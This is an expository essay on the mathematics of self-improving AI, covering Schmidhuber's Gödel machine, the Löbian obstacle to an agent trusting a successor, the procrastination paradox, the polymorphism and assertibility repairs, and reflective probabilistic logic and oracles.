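The switchbit is a single bit of memory that determines whether the machine hands control to the new program (1) or keeps running its present code and continues searching (0). The theorem to be proved is that switching to the new program at time t₁ yields more expected utility than continuing the search. The theorem must specify a time because checking a proof takes time, and a change that was worth making when the check began may be worthless when it ends.

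Once the machine has such a theorem, a short routine checks whether t₁ is still far enough ahead. If t₁ is too close, the search continues. Otherwise, the routine sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and starts the new program, which may overwrite the solver, the searcher and even the axioms.

### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is that when a machine takes the first change it can prove useful, switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The right-hand side of the target theorem is the utility of continuing to search, which already includes the benefit of everything the searcher would find later. If waiting were better, the inequality would be false, and the machine could not prove it from true axioms.

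Suppose the van program will run for 100 days. P delivers 40 parcels a day, and the searcher has found Q, which reliably delivers 46. If the machine passes over Q, the next change it finds, ten days later, will be a planner that delivers 50.

| Choice | Parcels in 100 days |
|---|---|
| Keep P and continue the search | 10 × 40 + 90 × 50 = 4,900 |
| Install Q and delete the searcher | 100 × 46 = 4,600 |
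| Install Q and keep the searcher | 10 × 46 + 90 × 50 = 4,960 |

A gate that compared only the planners would accept both ways of installing Q, but the target theorem is true only of the one that keeps the searcher.

The same comparison deals with the gate that the crude van program gave up on Monday. A faster gate that lets in routine R on Tuesday costs parcels from Tuesday onwards, and those losses count against Monday's change. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the levels of self-improvement into one, because a proof that a change is useful must already take account of the later changes it makes possible. (The machine then has to reason about what its successor will prove, and there is a limit on how far it can trust those proofs.)

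Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book on general-purpose AI, call the design theoretically optimal "under certain assumptions", which matter a good deal. Someone must be able to write the utility function in the formal language. The machine can use only improvements that it can prove from its axioms with the time and memory it has, and Gödel showed that any consistent theory with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. "Optimal" here means better than what the machine's own searcher would have found by continuing to search. If the searcher is poor, that standard is low, and the machine's choice may be far from the best program that exists.

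Schmidhuber also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. Read literally, this assumption is too weak, because consistent axioms can still describe a computer that runs twice as fast as the real one. A proof guarantees that a change will actually bring more utility only if the axioms it uses are true.

### One false axiom

In a Gödel machine, then, the self-model is accurate if the axioms about hardware and code are true. Suppose the van program has ten minutes between the arrival of the parcel list and the van's departure. A new version of Q needs 480 billion steps. According to a hardware axiom, the processor carries out at least a billion steps a second, so Q will finish within eight minutes. The other axioms imply that Q delivers 46 parcels whenever it finishes in time. The machine proves the target theorem and installs Q.

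But on hot mornings the processor slows down to 700 million steps a second. Q then needs more than eleven minutes, and the van stays in the garage. If one morning in five is hot, Q delivers an average of 0.8 × 46 = 36.8 parcels a day, which is worse than P. Checking the proof again would not expose the error, because every line follows from the axioms and a proof checker does not test whether the axioms match the processor. A trial on 100 real mornings, with the earlier rule of accepting Q after at most 13 failures, would have had about a 95% chance of rejecting Q.

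The problem can get worse after the change. Suppose the machine times itself on a hot morning and records the result as a theorem that contradicts the hardware axiom. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the searcher could "prove" a target theorem for a program that does nothing.

As a partial remedy, Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine should use probabilistic axioms, because real hardware makes errors. A slow morning is then unlikely instead of impossible, so observing one doesn't contradict the axioms. But the probability is also part of the self-model, and it can be wrong. If an axiom puts the chance of a slow morning at 1 per cent, the machine calculates Q's expected delivery as about 45.5 parcels and still installs Q. It would do better with axioms that let it estimate the rate from its own records.

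### Why nobody has run a full version

The encyclopedia article *Gödel machine* notes that no full implementation exists. One obstacle is the time the proof search can take. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among all possible proof-generating programs, giving less to longer ones. With ten possible instructions, each further instruction can cut a program's share by a factor of ten, so a program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10²⁰. Even if that program needs only 1,000 steps to write out its proof, the search could take about 10²³ steps, or three million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber proves that the searcher is optimal in the sense that this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the problem, but a constant factor as large as 10²⁰ still makes the search impractical.

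Schmidhuber expects the machine to improve its proof searcher early on. Some of the proofs needed to justify these changes may be easy, because the machine only has to show which of two utilities is higher, without calculating either. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the searcher is almost certainly worth the moment it takes to install the change. Programmers could also supply useful theorems from the start, though he leaves open which ones. The original, slow searcher still has to find the first proof that justifies a change.

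Michael Zhang, a doctoral student in Toronto, writes in his notes on the design that assuming such a searcher "almost feels like cheating", since building it must be as hard as building general AI. This is slightly unfair, because Schmidhuber does specify a searcher in full. But he doesn't supply a fast one, and Zhang is right that nearly all the difficulty is in building one.

The other obstacle is that few gains can be proved in an uncertain world. In Schmidhuber's example of a short proof, the machine gets the most reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its solver begins with a very long preparatory calculation. The machine can easily prove that it should stop calculating and start pressing. In some environments of this kind, it may then delete its proof searcher because further thinking brings no reward, which permanently ends self-improvement.

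The van program's axioms can't describe the roads so completely. Suppose they allow for traffic that jams exactly the streets Q prefers, and put no limit on how likely this is. Axioms this weak prove very little, and they can't prove that Q delivers more than P. The programmers could add a stronger axiom that rules such traffic out, but it might be false, which brings back the danger of the hot mornings.

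Schmidhuber replies that the axioms can include the standard rules of probability, which allows proofs about expected rewards like those people use to analyse learning methods. Those proofs also start from assumptions about where the data come from. He adds that if no proof of a change's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong, because engineers often adopt changes on the grounds that they worked in trials. Zhang and colleagues observe that practical self-improving systems have replaced the proof requirement with statistical estimates.

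### What the implementation work achieved

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked with him on an implementation in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink about its state a year later, in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Steunebrink's design has a solver, a searcher, and a scheduler that divides time between them. The searcher can rewrite the scheduler too.

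To run it, Steunebrink built Sleight, a system in which programs can inspect and change their own code, their variables and the list of calls in progress. 3-Lisp has an infinite tower of interpreters, but Sleight achieves the same effect of moving up or down a level with one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states, a design Steunebrink calls a "reflective bungalow". Sleight divides all work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer of the time had about 50 million opportunities a second to examine itself. By default, the inspected process stops during the inspection. A program can also inspect itself while it runs, but each inspection then changes what is being inspected.

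Steunebrink considered the problem of letting the machine inspect its own state at any moment solved. The part that would let it prove things about its future was unfinished. He was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs programs into a program that Sleight itself runs, so that the searcher could reason from them. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would work, since they normally assume that the facts stay fixed during the reasoning, and here the facts include the changing state of the prover itself.

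He was not relying on the approach either. He doubted that one could write a Gödel machine, start it and wait, and thought that people might have to teach, test and correct a growing system much as parents do. He was also working on a different architecture, meant to grow gradually.

### Proving a property instead of an improvement

Amin's 2026 proposal also requires proofs, but they have to establish less. A proposer submits a change together with evidence, and a small trusted gate checks the evidence against a stated policy. The proposer can be a person, a search procedure or a language model. Nobody needs to trust it, because a faulty proof fails the check. This suits language models, which can suggest both changes and proofs but often make mistakes. Amin thinks that these models, together with proof checkers that now work on large programs, make it practical to control reflective systems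 that earlier researchers found too hard to reason about.

Her main example is a tower of interpreters like the one in Black. The policy requires each change to be a conservative extension, which roughly means that whatever already worked must still give the same result. A change that lets a number act as multiplication is allowed, because (2 3 4) was an error before. A change that doubles every numerical result is not allowed, because (+ 1 2) would give 6 instead of 3. No valid proof exists for that change, so the proof checker Lean rejects it before it can take effect.

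Such a proof needs no utility function, no axioms about traffic, and no comparison with changes the system might find later. If every version preserves the results of the one before, the thousandth version also preserves those of the first, so small risks don't add up over many changes. The self-model has to be accurate about fewer things, but its formal description of the interpreter must still match the interpreter that is running.

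However, a change can satisfy the policy and still be useless, so the choice of policy matters. A policy of strict conservative extension would reject Q, because Q returns different routes for lists that P could already handle. The program could instead require a proof that a new planner includes every address and finishes within 500,000 steps. The version of Q with limited swaps could pass, but so could a planner that visits the addresses in alphabetical order. The program would still need to test which of them delivers more parcels.

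Amin's gates can also change, but only through the gate one level up. On Monday, the crude van program would have had to submit its faster gate to a higher one, whose policy could require every new gate to check the definition of "delivered". In any finite tower, though, the highest gate has no gate above it, so people have to get that one right themselves or leave it fixed. Amin lists the proof theory of repeated reflection as an open question.

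## Why a proof-based agent cannot trust a successor as strong as itself

In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its builders at IBM could not have predicted its moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they knew that the program searched for moves leading to winning positions, and that was enough to expect it to play for a win. According to the Vingean principle, trust in a system should rest in this way on knowing what it aims at and how it chooses, rather than on predicting its particular actions.

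A Gödel machine that keeps its proof searcher needs the same kind of trust, because its successor will make changes that the present machine can't foresee. It can't check those changes one at a time, but it might try to prove that whatever the successor does will be right, because the successor acts only on proofs. In their 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that an agent cannot complete this argument about a successor that uses the same theory as itself.

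### What the parent has to prove

Let G be the sentence "the goal is reached", and let T be a theory that contains arithmetic and whatever the agent knows about the world. The parent performs an action b only if T proves "if I do b, then G". It is considering whether to build a successor that runs on faster hardware but uses T and follows the same rule. Since the parent can read the successor's code, it can prove:

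(1) If the successor does b, then T proves that b leads to G.

Before it builds the successor, it needs something else:

(2) If the successor does b, then b leads to G.

To get from (1) to (2), the parent needs a third statement:

(3) If T proves that b leads to G, then b leads to G.

The parent doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs (3) for every b it might choose. Logicians write □φ for "T proves φ". The general pattern is then □φ → φ, with one such sentence for every sentence φ, and it is called the soundness schema for T. To most people it looks too obvious to need a proof. (The parent must also know that the successor will do something. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, suggests defining the goal so that an exhaustive search that finds nothing also counts as acceptable.)

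This example is adapted from the draft. Two memory registers hold whole numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. The parent agent may name the larger number. A right answer earns 20 dollars, silence earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs 1,000 dollars. The arithmetic stands in for a problem the parent has no time to solve, so the parent considers building a faster successor that names a number n only if T proves "the larger number is n".

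The numbers are 2 and 6, so the successor would lose 1,000 dollars if it named 5. If the larger number were 5, the other would have to be 3, but 5 × 3 is 15, not 12, so T proves that the larger number is not 5. If T also proved that it is 5, T would be inconsistent. To rule out this loss, the parent must therefore prove in T that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so the parent can't build the successor, even though the successor would have earned 20 dollars.

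### Löb's theorem

Gödel's theorem covers sentences that T can refute, such as "the larger number is 5". The parent also needs (3) for sentences that it hasn't settled either way. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that the difficulty extends to them:

If T proves □C → C, then T proves C.

In other words, T can confirm that a proof of C would be trustworthy only if T already proves C. The argument uses three facts about provability:

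- If T proves A, then T proves □A. T can describe the steps of checking a proof.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of "if A, then B" and a proof of A, one can join them and add B as the last line.
- T proves □A → □□A. This is the first fact again, but carried out inside T.

The argument also needs a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves this sentence, then C." Such a sentence exists for the same reason that a program can print its own text. Now suppose that T proves □C → C. Then T proves each of these lines:

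1. L ↔ (□L → C). This is how L was constructed.
2. □(L → (□L → C)). T proves the left-to-right half of line 1, so by the first fact it also proves that this half is provable.
3. □L → (□□L → □C). This uses the second fact twice. If L has a proof, then so does "□L → C", and if □L has a proof as well, then so does C.
4. □L → □□L. This is the third fact.
5. □L → □C. Line 4 supplies the extra condition in line 3.
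6. □C → C. This is the assumption, and the proof uses it only here.
7. □L → C. Lines 5 and 6 together give this.
8. L. By line 1, L is equivalent to line 7, which T has just proved.
9. □L. T has proved L, so the first fact applies.
10. C. Lines 7 and 9 give this.

The argument applies to any sentence C. If C is "0 = 1", then □C → C is equivalent to the statement that T is consistent, and the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a theory that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1.

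If C is "b leads to G", the result is the Löbian obstacle. The parent can prove (3) for an action b only if T already proves that b leads to G. It would have to prove this in advance for every action the successor might take, and would then have no use for the successor.

This matters to the argument for accurate self-models because the parent can face the problem even with a perfect model of its successor. Weaver points out that an agent may know perfectly that another agent reasons correctly within the same system, and may predict exactly what the other will do with a given proof, yet still be unable to infer that a statement is true from the fact that a proof of it exists.

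Weaver also describes a milder case, in which a machine builds an assistant that only searches for proofs and reports what it finds. When the assistant reports that it has proved a sentence, the machine can't act on the report, but it can ask for the proof and check it line by line. Checking a proof is often much faster than finding it, but doesn't help if the proof is astronomically long. It also can't help with a successor that will act on its own, because the proofs the successor will act on don't exist yet when the parent has to decide.

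### A chain that runs out

A parent can avoid the obstacle by using a stronger theory than its successor. Start with a theory T₀. Let T₁ consist of T₀ and, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". An agent that uses T₁ can prove (3) for a successor that uses T₀. T₂ extends T₁ with the corresponding axioms about T₁, and so on. If T₀ is true of the world, so are the other theories.

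Suppose the van program uses T₃ on Monday and rewrites itself every night, and each new version also acts on proofs. Tuesday's version can use T₂, Wednesday's T₁ and Thursday's T₀. On Thursday night the program can't approve another such successor. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would postpone this by less than three years. The program may still plan routes as well as before, since T₀ may contain everything it knows about roads, but it can no longer justify the further changes that recursive self-improvement requires.

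Starting from a stronger theory doesn't remove the limit. Let T_ω contain the axioms of all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. An agent that uses T_ω can trust a successor that uses any one of them. It can pick T₁₀₀₀ or T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ when it builds the successor, but after that only finitely many steps remain. Logicians can extend the series past T_ω by labeling further theories with larger infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

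The obstacle limits which target theorems the Gödel machine can prove. In the example of the van that runs for 100 days, keeping the searcher when installing Q was useful because the successor made a further change on day ten. To count that benefit without knowing the change, the machine has to show that any change its successor proves useful will be useful. This requires the soundness schema for its own axioms.

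A change that leaves the searcher and the axioms alone may avoid this obstacle. The same searcher will run whether or not the machine switches, so the machine may be able to show that one future is better without establishing whether the searcher is sound. This reasoning is less likely to work for a change to the searcher itself. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem remains true because it concerns only changes that the machine can prove useful, but the obstacle may rule out many changes that would make the machine better at improving itself.

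### Trust without a bottom

The chain ends because each theory is weaker than the one before it, down to a last one. One might instead look for an endless series T₁, T₂, T₃, …, in which each theory proves the next one sound, so that every agent could approve a successor.

Consistent series of this kind exist. To construct one, take a set theory, Z, that nearly all mathematicians believe to be consistent, and number all possible proofs in it. Let T_n consist of arithmetic and the axioms "if proof number n is not a proof of a contradiction in Z, then T_{n+1} is sound". For any particular n, a computer can check that proof number n does not end in a contradiction. T_n can therefore prove the condition, and hence that T_{n+1} is sound. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, since no theory in the series proves itself sound.

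The price of an endless series becomes clear if its agents have something to do. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call the resulting failure the procrastination paradox. Suppose that somebody must press a button at some time, and it doesn't matter when. Agent 1 can press it or leave it to agent 2, agent 2 can leave it to agent 3, and so on without end. Pressing takes a little effort, so agent i leaves the button alone if T_i proves that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it. All the agents know this rule. Agent i can now reason as follows in T_i:

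1. Suppose that no agent after me presses the button.
2. Then agent i + 1 doesn't press it. By the rule, T_{i+1} must prove that some agent after i + 1 does.
3. T_{i+1} is sound, so some agent after i + 1 does press it.
4. This contradicts the supposition. So some agent after me presses the button.

Agent i has proved that it can leave the button alone, so it does. Every other agent can prove the same thing, so no agent ever presses the button. Since each agent has correctly derived a false conclusion, the fault must lie in the theories.

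The example is a case of a general result, which Yudkowsky (2013) calls the Procrastination Theorem and credits to Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. He describes it in a short write-up from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that did much of this research. If each theory in an endless series extends ordinary arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A model of a theory is a collection of objects for which the theory's axioms are true. A nonstandard model of arithmetic contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also extra "numbers" that are larger than all of these. The theories can then prove that an agent with some number presses the button, because in their models that number is one of the extra ones, which no real agent has.

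In the series built from Z, the false belief is that Z is inconsistent, which every theory in the series proves. None of them can identify which proof in Z leads to a contradiction, because for each particular n they also prove that proof number n does not.

If the chain is finite, the button gets pressed, because the agent that uses T₀ can't prove anything useful about a successor and so presses it itself. A deadline has a similar effect, since if the button must be pressed by day 100, the agent on day 100 can't leave it to a successor. The paradox arises only when the goal has no deadline and the chain of trusted successors is endless.

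Some agents that reason with probabilities also fall into the paradox. The post *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes a sequence of such agents who may all be certain that somebody will press the button, even though none of them does.

### Counting the remaining rewrites

A more successful group of repairs avoids claims about the entire future. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. The simplest safe design requires a proof that the new version will leave the file alone until the next replacement, and a check that the code for replacing versions is unchanged. The designers then have to establish just once that the system's proof checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are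 true.

But if updates can also change the replacement code, the system must require a proof that the new version is safe, including its replacement code. That new code may rely on further proofs, so the argument has to work again for each later version.

Fallenstein and Kumar define Safe(t, v) to mean that version v, and any updated versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Safe(0, v) covers only what v does before it installs anything. Safe(t + 1, v) is true if v behaves safely and Safe(t, w) is true for every version w that v would install, so each update reduces t by one.

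Parametric polymorphism, a construction in the 2013 draft, uses this counting to let an agent trust a successor that uses the same theory. It adds to a theory T a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. It also adds an axiom for every sentence φ(κ) that may mention κ: if κ is greater than 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. These axioms let an agent using T trust T's conclusions, but with κ reduced by one.

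Suppose the first operating system installs an update w only if T proves Safe(κ, w). Its designers have checked that the first system leaves the file alone before any update. If κ is 0, there is nothing more to show. If κ is greater than 0, then T proved Safe(κ, w) for any w the system installs, so by the new axioms Safe(κ − 1, w) is true. Installing w is one update, and w is safe for κ − 1 more, so the first system is safe for κ updates. The successor can use the same T, κ and argument.

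Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out because T can't prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, T would prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ that doesn't mention κ, and it would be inconsistent. If the original theory is true, the axioms are true whichever ordinary number κ stands for. People outside the system can therefore set κ to any such number, such as a thousand or a million, and see that the result holds.

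The system can't do this for itself, because inside T the proof always ends after κ updates. This limit matters little for a goal such as never overwriting a file, because any violation would happen after some definite number of updates, and one can choose a larger κ. It matters more for the button, because a guarantee about the next κ agents doesn't show that the button will ever be pressed unless those agents must press it within κ steps.

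### Paying with very large sets

*Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, proposed a related technique called model polymorphism. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented it in HOL4, a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs) based on higher-order logic, or HOL. They worked with two copies of this logic. They proved their theorems in outer HOL, while inner HOL is a description of the same logic as a mathematical object within outer HOL.

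Earlier work had shown that outer HOL can prove that every theorem of inner HOL is true in all models of inner HOL. That isn't enough for trust, because a sentence that is true in a model might not be true. For example, inner HOL might prove that every update leaves a file alone, while the word "file" refers to something else in the chosen model. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore built a model in which the inner version of a sentence means the same as the outer sentence. Their program takes a sentence apart, proves for each part that its inner and outer meanings agree, and combines the results. It has about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof scripts.

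By Gödel's theorem, outer HOL can't prove that such a model exists without a further assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. A cardinal is the size of a set, and a strongly inaccessible one is larger than the set of all whole numbers. Collecting all the subsets of a smaller set always gives another smaller set, and so does combining smaller sets, as long as the number of sets combined is also less than the cardinal. A set of this size can contain an entire model of the usual mathematics, including HOL. Standard set theory, if it is consistent, can't prove that such a cardinal exists.

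Assuming one such cardinal lets outer HOL trust inner HOL, but inner HOL can't make the same assumption, so it can't trust a third copy. If outer HOL assumes two, one larger than the other, inner HOL can assume one. In general, outer HOL must assume n + 1 nested cardinals to trust proofs that assume n. The cardinals form a descending chain like the earlier one, with sets in place of theories.

The polymorphic step leaves the number of assumed cardinals as a variable. Let LCA(t) mean, roughly, that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, and let Safe(t, w) mean safety for t updates after w. An update w must come with a proof in inner HOL that, for every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, w). Outer HOL can then prove that, for every t, LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t, w), which assumes one more cardinal. But w was itself installed by an update, so safety for t updates after w gives safety for t + 1 updates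 from the version before it. For that earlier version, LCA(t + 1) therefore implies safety for t + 1 updates. This has the same form as the statement proved for w, so the same requirement can serve for every version.

In the end, somebody still has to accept LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that it holds in some model of HOL if there is a Mahlo cardinal, an even larger kind of infinite set. They add that this assumption is not uncommon in set theory, but it is an odd one for an operating system's file protection to depend on. In practice, the main risk is probably still a false axiom about the hardware, like the one that was wrong about the processor on hot mornings.

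The implementation proves reflection principles, statements of the form "if this is provable, then it is true". It isn't a self-modifying system, but Fallenstein and Kumar planned to apply their methods to one. MIRI announced that its next goal was to build toy agents that reason by model polymorphism inside a proof assistant.

### Acting on what one may assert

Weaver instead asks what should permit an agent to act. The easiest solution to the problem of the assistant is to let a proof of "A is provable" permit any action that a proof of A would permit. The machine can then act on its assistant's reports. Weaver shows that this rule still permits too little. For example, the machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without proving A or proving "A is provable". It ought to be able to act in either case, but the rule doesn't permit it to.

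A similar problem arises with statements about all numbers. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether one could design a theory that proves "A(n) for every n" whenever it proves "for every n, A(n) is provable". Weaver shows that no consistent theory can do this if it contains enough arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms. Let A(n) say that n is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1. The theory can prove that each A(n) is provable, because if n isn't such a code number, a finite check confirms it, and if n is, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If the theory also had the property Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted, it would prove that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, and so prove its own consistency.

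Weaver instead adds the notion of assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a formal proof in a particular system. The rules allow one to infer "A is assertible" from A, but they omit the general principle that whatever is assertible is true, because adding it would lead to a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". From L one could infer both that L is assertible and that it isn't, so L must be false. With the omitted principle, one could also prove that L is true. Weaver's rules are consistent without that principle.

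A system with these rules can prove that all of its own theorems are assertible. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system hasn't proved that they are true. Weaver then adds a rule that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. In the register game, the parent learns that its assistant has proved "the larger number is 6". It concludes that this sentence is assertible, so it may answer. The rule also handles the either-or case and the statements about all numbers.

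The rule seems safe, since Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the enlarged system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, and never proves that one is assertible. But the proof is about the system, and comes from someone who already accepts the original axioms. The agent itself can't prove that acting on an assertible sentence will earn the 20 dollars. Its designers have made that judgement for it and written it into the rule.

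Weaver suggests that one way out is to forbid the successor to act on its own. It may think and report, but the first agent does the acting. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change. Weaver also offers a construction for successors that do act. The first agent needs a proof that an action makes true the statement "the goal is reached" preceded by κ₁ repetitions of "it is assertible that". The second agent needs κ₂ repetitions, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, the third needs κ₃, and so on. All the agents use the same system, and each can justify starting the next.

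A sequence of natural numbers can't decrease by one forever, so the symbols κ₁, κ₂ and so on can't all stand for ordinary natural numbers. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. He doubts that the problem, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed it, has a solution without this feature.

### Does the obstacle matter?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not expect this difficulty to block AI, since an engineer could always loosen a machine's rule for accepting successors or add a soundness axiom by hand. They wanted to know whether one could explain why the resulting trust was justified. That is a more modest aim than the word "obstacle" may suggest, and a critic can reasonably ask whether anyone needs the explanation.

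One reason for doubt is that an agent can improve a great deal without changing its logic. The van program could rewrite its planner every night and leave its proof checker and axioms alone. If the gate requires a proof that each new planner visits every address, and the new planner doesn't act on proofs, the program never has to reason about a successor's proofs. This matches the simple version of Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system, in which the replacement mechanism stays fixed. The program's builders still have to trust T, but they would have to do that for the first version anyway.

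Even the proof checker can change to some extent. Fallenstein and Kumar describe Milawa, a theorem prover that replaces its entire checker if it receives a proof that the old checker could also prove everything the new one accepts. This proof doesn't need to show that the old checker's theorems are true. A faster checker can pass this test, but one with stronger axioms can't. A system that improves itself this way may therefore find proofs much sooner, but it never gains the power to prove anything new.

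The obstacle applies in full only when the successor acts on its own proofs, the parent can't inspect those proofs in advance, and the parent requires a proof that the goal will be reached. An agent that has to redesign how it justifies actions meets all three conditions. An agent can avoid this situation by keeping a fixed test for approving actions, but it then gives up improvements to that test.

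A second reason for doubt is that real agents don't prove that their actions will succeed. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noting in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties through a series of successors. The register game shows how much this changes. If the parent gives a probability p to the successor's answer being wrong, building it has an expected value of

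20(1 − p) − 1000p = 20 − 1020p

dollars. This is positive whenever p is below about 2 per cent. Most mathematicians would give a much smaller probability to the inconsistency of ordinary arithmetic, so an agent that shared their opinion would build the successor at once.

Defenders of the research reply that the formal model isolates a more general problem. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises an argument by Fallenstein and Soares that both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox matter beyond the particular formalism. The button example supports this better than the register game does, because some probabilistic agents fail in the same way. An abstract published by the Future of Life Institute, which funded some of the work, gives a more practical reason. Agents designed to be highly reliable will probably use formal deduction sometimes, for example to reason about other programs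 and future versions of themselves. They would then meet the obstacle in the cases where their designers wanted a proof.

This seems a fair defence of studying the problem, but it doesn't show that the logical repairs are the right answer. People trust arithmetic without deriving its soundness from arithmetic. They have used it for a long time, understand what its axioms are about, and have never found a contradiction. None of this is a proof, so a machine that accepts only proofs can't use it.

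## Self-trust in agents that reason with probabilities

A machine that works with probabilities could treat arithmetic's long record without a contradiction as evidence that arithmetic is consistent, and judge a successor's reasoning in the same way. To do so, it needs probabilities for facts that follow from what it knows but that it hasn't yet worked out, such as whether Q will finish on tomorrow's list. Textbook probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty, called logical uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner has already drawn every conclusion from what it knows. An agent's future output is also a fact of this kind, so part of its self-model consists of probabilities about itself.

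### Löb's theorem with probabilities

Write P(φ) for the probability the agent gives to the sentence φ. A probabilistic version of the soundness schema would be "if P(φ) is at least 0.99, then φ". If Löb's theorem carried over, the agent could prove this only for sentences that it could already prove. As Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013, it doesn't. His counterexample works for any contradiction, such as F, the sentence "0 = 1":

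1. The agent proves that F is false.
2. It can then also prove that it gives "F is false" a probability above 0.99, or above any other number below 1.
3. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so the agent can prove that P(F) is below 0.01.
4. "P(F) is at least 0.99" is therefore false, and a false statement implies anything. The agent has proved "if P(F) is at least 0.99, then F" without proving F.

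If step 3 used proofs instead of probabilities, the theory T would have to prove that it never proves 0 = 1. This would mean proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if T is consistent.

For an agent that reasons with probabilities, the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem breaks down at line 4, which says that if T proves L, then T proves that it proves L. An agent that gives L a probability of exactly 0.99 can be sure only that this probability is above 0.989, 0.9899, or any other number below 0.99. Line 7 therefore covers only probabilities slightly higher than the one L mentions, so line 8 no longer follows.

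Armstrong concluded that identical probabilistic agents could trust each other to within an arbitrarily small margin, without each successor needing a weaker theory. This conclusion doesn't rule out the procrastination paradox, and it assumes someone can find probabilities with the right properties, including probabilities for sentences about those same probabilities.

### A sentence about one's own probability

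Let S be the sentence "the probability I give to this sentence is below one half". An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly could not give S a consistent probability. If it gave S a probability of 0.4, it would know that S is true and should raise the probability to 1. But then it would know that S is false and should lower the probability to 0, which makes S true again. A probability of exactly one half also fails, because it is not below one half, so S would be false.

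Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way out by asking for slightly less. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a "loophole" in a theorem of 1936, in which Alfred Tarski showed that a rich enough language can't define truth for its own sentences. Their agent satisfies the following condition for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

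if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The agent is thus certain of its own probabilities to within any margin, but never certain of an exact value. The condition still rules out a probability of 0.4 for S, because the agent would be certain that the figure lies between 0.3 and 0.45, and therefore certain of S. It rules out 0.6 in the same way. If the probability is one half, the agent is certain that the figure lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but it can't tell whether the figure is slightly below one half. It gives that possibility a probability of one half, which matches the probability it gives S, because S is the claim that the figure is below one half.

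A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the condition for all sentences at once. The resulting self-model is very good but not perfect. P(S) is exactly one half, so S is false, but the agent gives it an even chance of being true. The agent can prove that its error in estimating P(S) is below 0.01, 0.001, or any other particular margin, but it can't prove a single statement that covers all margins. If it could, it would know the exact value of P(S), and the paradox would return.

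No bounded agent can use this result as it stands, because the proof shows that suitable probabilities exist without giving a way to calculate them. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that invited comments on the draft, cautions that the Löbian obstacle remains until someone supplies a computable version and shows a self-modifying agent using it. A reader also objected in a comment that nobody had shown the probabilities to be definable in the language they are about. This objection seems fair if one wants a self-model, because the agent's sentences contain a symbol for its own probabilities, and the theorem makes that symbol behave properly, but the agent has no procedure for finding the probabilities.

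### Programs that ask about themselves

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, let programs look up probabilities by consulting an oracle. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives programs answers they couldn't compute. The best-known oracle determines whether an ordinary program will ever finish. It can't do this for every program that consults the oracle itself, for the same reason that no ordinary program can solve the halting problem.

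A reflective oracle does answer questions about programs that consult it. Each question names a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p. M may toss coins and may put questions of its own to the oracle. If M always finishes with a 0 or a 1, three rules apply:

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is below p, the oracle answers no.
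- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

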